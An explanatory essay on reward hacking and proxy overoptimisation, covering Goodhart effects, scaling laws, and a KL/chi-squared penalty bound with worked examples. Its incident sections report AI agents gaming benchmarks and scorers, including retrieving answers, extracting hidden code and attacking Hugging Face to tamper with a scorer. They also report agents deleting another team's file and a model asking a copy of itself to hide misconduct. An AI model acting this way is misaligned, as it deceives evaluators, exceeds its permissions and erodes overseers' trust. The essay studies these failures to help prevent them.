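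A low average error guarantees a low regret if no answer is too rare. If the average error is ε and every answer has a share of at least p, the error on any answer is at most ε/p. The regret for any proxy is at most twice its largest error, so here it is at most 2ε/p. With p = 1% and an average error of 0.0005, the regret is at most 0.1.

This guarantee is useless for a language model, because there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ ways to string together 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so some answers must have a share below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. The worst case is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a network does not learn about each answer separately and may judge an unfamiliar answer correctly if it resembles familiar ones. But the designers can't tell from a low average error whether the network judges a particular rare answer correctly, and optimisation favours whichever answers the network overrates.

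Collecting more data from the same source improves the proxy slowly, because even a large sample can miss a rare way to exploit it, just as a sample of ordinary driving can miss stationary cars. Pan and colleagues mention earlier experiments on Atari games in which the reward predictor was frozen, so it was not updated on the agent's new behaviour. The agent eventually got a high predicted score but a low actual score. In another early case, an agent trained with a learned reward for Pong hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

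The same preferences can also fit several reward functions. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a judge preferring outcome A to outcome B depends on the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose two reward functions for the self-driving car both give 0 for arriving on time and 1 for arriving early, so that 73% of judges prefer the early arrival. One function gives −7 for a crash and the other gives −100. About one judge in 1,100 would choose the crash over arriving on time under the first function, presumably by mistake, and practically none would under the second. Even if the first function were correct, 1,000 such comparisons would have a 40% chance of containing no vote for the crash, so the data could easily fit both functions.

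But only the first function favours driving fast. Suppose fast driving gets the car there early 95% of the time and ends in a crash 5% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 × 7 = 0.6 under the first function, which is better than arriving on time, and 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 under the second, which is far worse. The judges' comparisons of single outcomes show that they think crashes are bad, but not how much risk of a crash they would accept. Designers could ask them about risky choices directly if they knew which risks the system would later face.

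### Tests and benchmark scorers

For some tasks, mainly in software, a program can check the result without human judges. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. If a program should sort lists of numbers, passing three tests shows that it sorts the three tested lists correctly. A program that stores the three answers also passes. The tests do not check other lists, or whether the code is secure and readable. If an agent can edit the test files, a pass may not even show that the three outputs were right.

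In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat in these ways, and compared three methods of catching them: running extra tests hidden from the agent, having a language model judge the work, and checking for edits to the test files. They also reviewed cases by hand. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, but the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. One likely reason is that honest bugs can also cause hidden tests to fail, so a failure doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

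Developers use automatic checks both as rewards in training and as scores in evaluations. An evaluation does not change the model, but its score is still a proxy for the model's capability. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluators now need to think about loopholes too, partly because models may have learned to exploit them during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past incidents and found eight recurring flaws in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. They turned these flaws into a checklist for designers and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search a benchmark for exploits. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, because frontier models hack rewards spontaneously.

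MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) collects several recent cases. In one, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Claude might have solved some of those problems anyway, but if that judgement is right, only the other 37% of the successes are evidence that it could. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the answers online. It documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

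In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, could not get a usable measurement of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up.

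With cheating counted as failure, METR's usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. With cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks had no data left. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its scorer could record whether a task had ended in success, but the time horizon also depended on whether the success was legitimate. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR states that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

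Agents can target the scorer itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The inquiry found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

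The rate of cheating varies widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from accompanying data. The models used these exploits in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model.

The other comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test in more detail. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several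 teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's own page, Faisal's article and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
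| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates come from chosen scenarios, so they don't show how often a model cheats in everyday use. They also cover more than strict reward hacking, since an agent can cross a boundary without raising any score. METR points out that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate, so figures from different tests are not comparable. Within Gray Swan's test, though, rates vary widely, from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models alone, so current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating.

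### Patching the proxy when an exploit appears

A designer might expect the first proxy to be wrong and correct it whenever an exploit turns up, which often works. Once someone has seen the parked car, they can replace average speed with commute time, at least in a simulator. Systems like BenchJack can find some loopholes before a model does. When mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as in a game, correcting the proxy this way may be enough.

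A patch can also be too narrow. Suppose the designers keep average speed as the proxy but add a heavy penalty for any car that stands still. The ramp car can then creep forward at 0.1 metres per second. In the earlier example with twenty-one cars, the average speed would still be about 22.9 metres per second, compared with 20 if the car merged normally. The ramp car would take three hours and twenty minutes to cover its 1,200 metres, so the people in it would be hardly better off, and an alarm that detects stationary cars would no longer sound.

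Patching also depends on somebody noticing the exploit. Pan and colleagues tested whether software could notice exploits by comparing a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy that people had already judged acceptable. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a road where several lanes narrow to one, but 45.2% on the epidemic simulator. Another scored 88.1% on the epidemic simulator but 57.1% on one version of the junction. On the version with the parked cars, the best score was 71.4%. These detectors date from 2022, and the language-model judge in *EvilGenie* suggests that better ones now exist for code. But newer detectors share a problem that Pan and colleagues identify, which is that the policy learns to get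 past a detector if designers add the detector's verdict to the training objective.

Even without such training, patching changes which exploits remain. Suppose a proxy has five obvious exploits and five subtle ones. In each round of review, the designers have a 90% chance of finding and removing each obvious exploit and a 10% chance of finding and removing each subtle one. After three rounds, they can expect about 3.6 of the ten to remain, almost all of them subtle. The proxy has improved, but the designers now see far fewer exploits per round and may conclude that it is nearly perfect.

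METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because such visible problems suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. Such evasion was plausible partly because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR believes a conventional test before release cannot rule out evasion, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

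The 0.8% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra has two possible explanations. OpenAI may have trained the model to cheat less, or the model may cheat in ways that the test misses. The first is simpler, and there is no direct evidence for the second. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers cannot easily patch a model for those scenarios. A model could still recognise that it is being tested, however, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

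How much a patched proxy helps also depends on how thoroughly training searches for high scores. A learner that tries only a few strategies may never find the remaining exploits, but a more powerful learner is more likely to find at least one, which is all it needs to get a high score without doing what was intended.

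## Why does harder optimisation turn a small error into a large loss?

A more thorough search can help even when the proxy is wrong. Suppose a designer picks the best of 100 answers by proxy score, and each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error. Both the true values and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen answer has a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, because values and errors vary equally and so each contributes half of the score on average. An answer picked at random would be worth 0 on average.

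Searching harder increases both the disappointment and the benefit. The best of 10,000 answers scores about 5.4 on the proxy and has a true value of about 2.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true values and the errors both average zero, then

expected true value = proxy score × V_true/(V_true + V_error)

where V_true and V_error are the variances of the true values and the errors. Even if the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, the best of 100 answers would score about 7.9 and be worth about 0.8, which is still better than a random choice. Under these assumptions the true value always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in the true value must have some other cause, such as a different kind of error (occasional enormous errors, for instance, which a later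 section covers).

### Goals that compete for the same resource

True reward can fall when the proxy leaves out something that competes with what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where everything people value draws on limited resources and the proxy covers only some of it. In a small version of the model, a website fills its feed with a share x of posts that earn advertising money and a share y of posts from friends, so x + y = 1. The true reward is √x + √y and the proxy is √x. The square roots give each kind of post diminishing returns.

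| Share of advertising posts, x | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the website starts at x = 0.2, optimising the proxy helps at first, because advertising posts are scarce and an extra one is worth more than the friend's post it replaces. The true reward peaks at x = 0.5, returns to its starting value at x = 0.8, and then falls below it. The last step, from 0.99 to 1, raises the proxy by only 0.005 but lowers the true reward by 0.095, about nineteen times as much. Posts from friends don't count towards the proxy, so an optimiser will remove any number of them for the smallest increase in √x. If the website had started at x = 0.6, the true reward would have fallen from the first step.

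Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a larger example, in which a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with each at 5. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. A system that fully optimises only revenue and engagement ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, the true reward also rose, levelled off and fell, whichever two of the four made up the proxy.

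They prove that this happens under quite general conditions. The true reward must rise with every attribute, every attribute must use up some of the shared resource, and the proxy must leave out at least one attribute. Complete optimisation is then certain to push the true reward below any level one cares to name if two further conditions hold:

- Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.
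- Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition if total benefit and total resource use are each sums across the attributes, the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and increasing an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resource.

The second condition determines how bad the loss can get. In the feed example, y cannot go below zero, so the true reward never drops below 1. Suppose instead that x and y can take any values that add up to 0, with a true reward of −e^(−x) − e^(−y) and a proxy of −e^(−x). At x = 0 the proxy is −1 and the true reward is −2. At x = 5 the proxy has risen to −0.007 and the true reward has fallen to about −148. As x increases further, the true reward keeps falling without limit, even though the proxy can never rise more than 1 above its value at x = 0.

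However, full optimisation may still increase the true reward if the omitted attribute matters little and cannot fall far. With a true reward of √x + 0.1√y in the feed example, moving from x = 0.2 to x = 1 raises the true reward from 0.54 to 1.00, just short of its peak of 1.005. The result therefore doesn't show that every incomplete proxy is dangerous. It also assumes that the goals compete. A clearer explanation may make an answer both more popular and more useful, and in that case a proxy that counted only popularity would do no harm.

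Time can be the scarce resource too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward the final goal but also give a little reward for an intermediate step. Suppose a machine takes 100 steps to make a chair and gets a reward of 100 for each one, an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for each step spent sharpening tools, a machine that sharpens tools for ever gets 5 per step and never makes a chair. The error is a twentieth of the reward for a chair, but the true return drops to zero. A weaker optimiser that never discovered endless sharpening would keep making chairs.

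### How the limits on behaviour redirect the optimisation

The proxy return and the true return each rise fastest in one fixed direction, as in the proof that almost every proxy is hackable. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true return. With no limits on the policy, training could continue in that direction for ever without lowering the true return. But no policy can spend less than 0% of its time on anything, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains how limits like this can turn a direction that raises the true return into one that lowers it.

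A chatbot whose answers are flattering, accurate or rambling illustrates this. The rewards are invented, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart.

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Share at the start | Share when rambling stops | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3 | 1 | 33% | 60% | 100% |
| Accurate | 2 | 3 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Proxy return | | | 1.67 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
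| True return | | | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.00 |

Training changes the shares in whatever way raises the proxy return most for the distance moved. It first replaces rambling answers, mostly with flattering ones but partly with accurate ones, and both returns rise. Once the rambling answers have gone, training can raise the proxy return further only by replacing accurate answers with flattering ones. Each percentage point shifted this way adds 0.01 to the proxy return and takes 0.02 from the true return, which ends up lower than it was before training.

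The possible shares form a triangle, whose corners are the policies that always give one kind of answer. In larger problems, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always choose the same action in a given situation. Training that follows the steepest path goes straight until it hits a face, then turns and continues along it. After each turn, the new direction may lower the true return. The proxy return also rises more slowly per unit of distance, and the paper uses this slowdown in an early-stopping rule described in a later section.

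The polytope also shows how a tiny error can decide the outcome. If the proxy gives 2.49 to flattering answers and 2.51 to accurate ones, full optimisation produces only accurate answers, for a true return of 3. If the scores are swapped, it produces only flattering answers, for a true return of 1. Stopping once the rambling answers have gone would give a true return of about 2 in either case, because the difference of 0.02 hardly affects the path until the final choice between the two corners.

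To find out how common such falls are, the researchers generated small environments of several types, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. In each one they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies, some very close to the true reward and others far from it. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of intensity, which produced 30,400 data points. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Falls were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward, and less severe when the agent gave less weight to the future.

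The true return fell in this way in 19.3% of experiments, so such falls are common and don't need a specially constructed environment. But the rewards were random numbers, not attempts to describe a goal, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. It also includes falls of any size, even those that left the true return well above its starting point.

### When the policy moves beyond the proxy's data

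The proxy in these examples has a fixed, simple formula. A reward model adds another problem, because it may overrate rare answers, which optimisation then makes common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial signs of quality dominate the score for such answers. Length is a typical case. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training against it then produces answers that are far too long.

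Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 using GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

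The true reward rose and then fell in both cases. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model, two formulas fit the change in true reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, α is the true reward gained per unit of distance at first, and β is the rate at which this gain shrinks. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold for very small distances. The proxy score rises more steeply than α alone implies, and they attribute this difference to random error like that in the example with 100 answers. They attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data.

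The best-of-n formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where R = 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25 and the KL divergence is 6.25. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The whole gain would disappear at d = 5, which would require choosing from about 200 billion answers.

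Reinforcement learning can move much further. In its formula, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, R peaks at about 1.8 when d = 4.5, and the gain is gone at d = 12.2. In the experiments without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who trained for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would therefore lose the whole gain, while the proxy score continued to rise.

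The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the true reward fell more slowly, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than guessing. The "true" reward was itself a network, so the experiment does not cover the gap between the judges' verdicts and what people really want.

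Later work suggests that the pattern extends to methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

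Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers suit any given prompt. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the base policy can then gain at most

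σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term limits how selective the policy can be, and the other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With N = 2pM, p = 1% and M = 300,000, the data limit the gain to 4.2σ. A hundred times as much data raises the limit only to 5.2σ. Moving the policy further from the base policy than the data support cannot raise this limit.

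They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest true reward reached by best-of-n closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

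The theory explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct in their proof is the best possible estimate from the available data, and raising the expected score on such a proxy always raises the expected true reward. An answer that the data don't cover would get an average score. In their model, a shortage of data therefore only limits the gain. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to overrate answers that the data barely cover, as real reward models sometimes do.

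In other recent experiments, the change in true score ranges from a steep fall to no fall. The steepest fall was in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models on rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) and tested the models on questions from a different source. In science, the true score peaked at 67.5% and fell by 22 percentage points within 600 training steps. In medicine, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The fall in medicine was small, but anyone relying on the proxy would have thought the model was still improving.

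The evidence from best-of-n is milder. *APLOT* (2025) compared several reward models on answers from Qwen 2.5 models. Some of the true scores levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, equivalent to choosing from only about 19 answers. With the paper's own reward model, trained by a different method, true scores rose steadily over the whole range tested, which is encouraging, though they could still fall beyond it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) selected from up to 405 answers with three reward models. Of the three, the standard model gave its selected answers the highest scores, but those answers had the lowest true scores. This is evidence of a larger gap between proxy and true reward, but not necessarily of harm, because the answers it selected may still be better than a random one.

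### Sudden drops in more capable systems

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are smooth, so a developer who measured the true reward now and then could see the peak coming. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can also drop without warning as the learner becomes more capable. Their largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them, three in traffic and one in the epidemic simulation, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which they call a phase transition. In the fifth, the insulin simulator, it declined gradually.

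At each transition examined, the larger network found a qualitatively different strategy. At the junction, it parked the cars instead of merging them. In the epidemic, it imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller network, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This strategy scored well on the proxy, which left out the political cost of strict rules when few people were visibly ill.

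The simplified junction suggests why such a change can be sudden. Merging smoothly had a proxy reward of 2, merging slowly had 1, and standing still had 3. If a learner gradually slows the ramp car, its reward falls at first, so it will probably go back to merging smoothly. A more capable learner is more likely to get past slow merging and find the higher reward for stopping, and its behaviour then changes completely. Tests on smaller networks would have shown only good merging, and extrapolating from them would have predicted more of it.

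Pan and colleagues also varied capabilities other than network size. Letting the traffic system choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic system better information, had a similar but smaller effect. Harder optimisation of the proxy explains these two results less well, since the proxy reward did not rise. They may only show that a more flexible system has more ways to get the same proxy score, some of which earn less true reward.

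For the other four of their nine proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. In Riverraid, for instance, the researchers rewarded networks for surviving without shooting. Larger networks generally flew more skilfully. They survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true game score. These experiments used small, specialised networks, so their results are historical evidence about the mechanism rather than a guide to current language models.

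Gao and colleagues got a different result when they varied the size of the language model they were optimising. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger model started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but it did not overoptimise more. However, they compared only two sizes, and both models began by imitating human answers and stayed fairly close to them. Neither model could deliberately manipulate its evaluator, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

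A more recent experiment did find a threshold in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how often models hacked their reward, and how well they could predict what the evaluator would accept and explain how to exploit it. In one environment, hacking appeared only in models large enough to show this understanding. The paper's hacking score was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The same pattern may not hold elsewhere, since safety training can partly suppress hacking in a model that understands the evaluator.

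Current models can also exploit a proxy without being trained on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid environments for language models. Each environment had a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without training on these tasks, frontier models scored highly on the visible reward but did worse on the hidden objective. Some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a model that understood it better might have behaved less safely.

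## Why does staying close to familiar behaviour limit the damage?

Optimising a proxy does the most harm when it makes rare behaviour common. One remedy is to keep the policy close to the base policy while optimising, so that rare behaviour stays fairly rare.

Designers trust a proxy because it has agreed with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. That agreement rules out large errors on common behaviour, but not on rare behaviour. A policy that stays close to the base policy produces rare behaviour almost as seldom as the base policy does, so the proxy's largest errors have little effect on its return. A policy that moves far away, like the one that parks cars on the ramp, can frequently produce behaviour on which the proxy is badly wrong.

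Laidlaw and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem. It gives a lower bound on a policy's true return, based on how much the proxy return has risen, how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards.

### Proof of the bound

The proxy and the true reward may be on different scales, so the proof begins by converting both to standard scores:

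Z(s,a) = (R(s,a) − J(π_base, R))/σ_R

Z̃(s,a) = (R̃(s,a) − J(π_base, R̃))/σ_R̃

Under the base policy, each score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the average of their product is r. For a new policy π, let G be the average of Z and G̃ the average of Z̃. Then G and G̃ are the gains in true and proxy return over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations. Designers can observe G̃ but want to know G.

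The best linear prediction of Z̃ from Z is rZ, and the error of this prediction is e = Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy, e has an average of 0 and a variance of

E_base[e²] = E_base[Z̃²] − 2r·E_base[Z̃Z] + r²·E_base[Z²] = 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

This variance limits the error on every kind of behaviour. If the base policy spends a share p of its time on a situation-action pair with error e, that pair adds p·e² to the variance, so e can be at most √((1 − r²)/p). With r = 0.9, the limit is about 0.6 standard deviations for behaviour that takes up half the time and nearly 14 for behaviour that takes up a thousandth of it.

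Under the new policy, the average of e is G̃ − rG. Its average under the base policy is 0, so subtracting that average changes nothing:

G̃ − rG = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)·e

Here the sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. Dividing one factor by √μ_base and multiplying the other by it gives

G̃ − rG = Σ [√μ_base · e] · [(μ_π − μ_base)/√μ_base]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that if we multiply two lists of numbers term by term and add up the products, the total is at most the square root of the first list's sum of squares times the square root of the second's. The squares of the left-hand brackets add up to E_base[e²], which is 1 − r². Those of the right-hand brackets add up to Σ (μ_π − μ_base)²/μ_base. Expanding the square turns this into the average probability ratio minus 1, which is the chi-squared divergence χ². Therefore

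G̃ − rG ≤ √((1 − r²)·χ²)

Since r is positive, rearranging gives the theorem:

G ≥ (1/r) · (G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

The proof requires the new policy to do only things that the base policy sometimes does, because otherwise the proof would involve dividing by zero. The proof is also why the result uses the chi-squared divergence, whereas developers of language models normally use the KL divergence. The next section compares the two.

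### From the bound to a training objective

The theorem guarantees an improvement in true return whenever the bracket is positive, which means that

G̃/√χ² > √(1 − r²)

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance from the base policy. It has to exceed 0.44 if the correlation r is 0.9, and 0.87 if r is 0.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to Z̃ alone, this ratio can never exceed 1, so at r = 0.5 it has to fall in the narrow range between 0.87 and 1.

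The factor 1/r might suggest that a worse proxy guarantees a larger gain, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can be at most

√χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r

For a policy at a distance of √χ² = 1, this maximum is 0.63 standard deviations if r = 0.9, 0.27 if r = 0.5 and 0.05 if r = 0.1. (The paper's text describes the bound as decreasing in r, but the maximum it proves increases with r.)

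Multiplying the bound by rσ_R̃ and leaving out the base policy's proxy return, which is a constant, gives an objective for training:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃·√(1 − r²)

Laidlaw said in his talk that the proxy term alone might lead to hacking and that the penalty term keeps the policy close to the base policy. If r = 1, the penalty disappears because the proxy is as good as the true reward. As r approaches 0, the penalty becomes at least as large as any possible gain in proxy return, so the best choice is to keep the base policy.

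A policy that maximises this objective can't be hacking the proxy as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The base policy is always an option, and its bound is zero because its proxy gain and divergence are both zero. The policy with the highest bound must therefore have a bound of at least zero, and a true return no lower than the base policy's. Training may not find that policy, but designers who can estimate r and χ² can calculate the bound for the policy they get and reject it if the bound is negative.

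### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers. Failed answers are worth 0, good answers are worth 1, and a few answers exploit a flaw in the proxy and do real harm.

| Answer | Share under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 50.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 49.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploiting | 0.1% | 3 | −10 |

The base policy has a proxy return of 0.493 and a true return of 0.48. The standard deviations are 0.506 for the proxy and 0.600 for the true reward, and their correlation is 0.74. Fully optimising the proxy produces an exploiting answer every time, which gives a true return of −10.

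A cautious alternative is to multiply each answer's share by 1 plus its standardised proxy score. The standardised scores are −0.97, 1.00 and 4.96, so the multipliers are 0.03, 2.00 and 5.96. The new shares add up to 1 because the standardised scores average zero under the base policy. Good answers make up 98.1% of the total, which adds 0.49 to the true return. Exploiting answers become six times as common but still make up only 0.6% of the total, and their increase lowers the true return by 0.05. The true return is 0.92.

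This kind of reweighting gives the largest possible proxy gain for its distance from the base policy. Both G̃ and χ² are 1, so the ratio in the test for improvement is 1, above the required 0.68.

| Policy | Failed | Good | Exploiting | Proxy return | True return | Minimum true return by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.9% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reweighted | 1.3% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
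| Best by the penalised objective | 0% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Full optimisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −10 | −12.9 |

The best policy would give only good answers, for a true return of 1. Maximising the penalised objective leads to a slightly different policy because exploiting answers still score higher on the proxy. The penalty keeps their share from rising above 0.8%, because any further increase would raise the divergence penalty by more than the proxy return.

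In this example, the theorem guarantees that the reweighted policy gains at least 0.26, well below the actual gain of 0.44. A later section derives a tighter bound.

### The risk of overestimating the correlation

The penalty depends on r, which designers have to estimate. If they assume a correlation of 0.9 in the example instead of the correct 0.74, the penalised objective leads to a policy with 1.2% exploiting answers and a true return of 0.87, still well above the base policy's 0.48. If they assume 0.99, the share of exploiting answers rises to 6.3% and the true return falls to 0.30, which is worse than the base policy.

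Underestimating r is safe. If the bound is positive for some value of r, it is also positive for any higher value, because a higher r makes the penalty smaller. Cautious designers can therefore use the lowest correlation they think plausible, though the improvement will be smaller.

But a sample of ordinary behaviour can miss the rare cases that lower the correlation, as it could at the junction. If the designers judge 1,000 answers from the base policy, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no exploiting answers. The estimated correlation is then 1, so the penalty is zero and training becomes full optimisation, with a true return of −10. Error bars calculated from the sample in the usual way wouldn't help, because the sample contains no disagreements to calculate them from.

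Laidlaw and colleagues connect r to a reward model's error, which developers already try to reduce. If the mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. In the example, the proxy is wrong only about exploiting answers, by 13 points, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 169 = 0.169. This is 47% of the true reward's variance, so r must be at least 0.53. Its actual value is 0.74.

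This result concerns the average error under the base policy's real distribution, so an error estimate from a small sample can miss answers that exploit the proxy in the same way. The calculation also treats whatever the judges' scores measure as the true reward, so the theorem's guarantee applies to the judges' approval, even when that differs from what the designers wanted.

### Quantilisers

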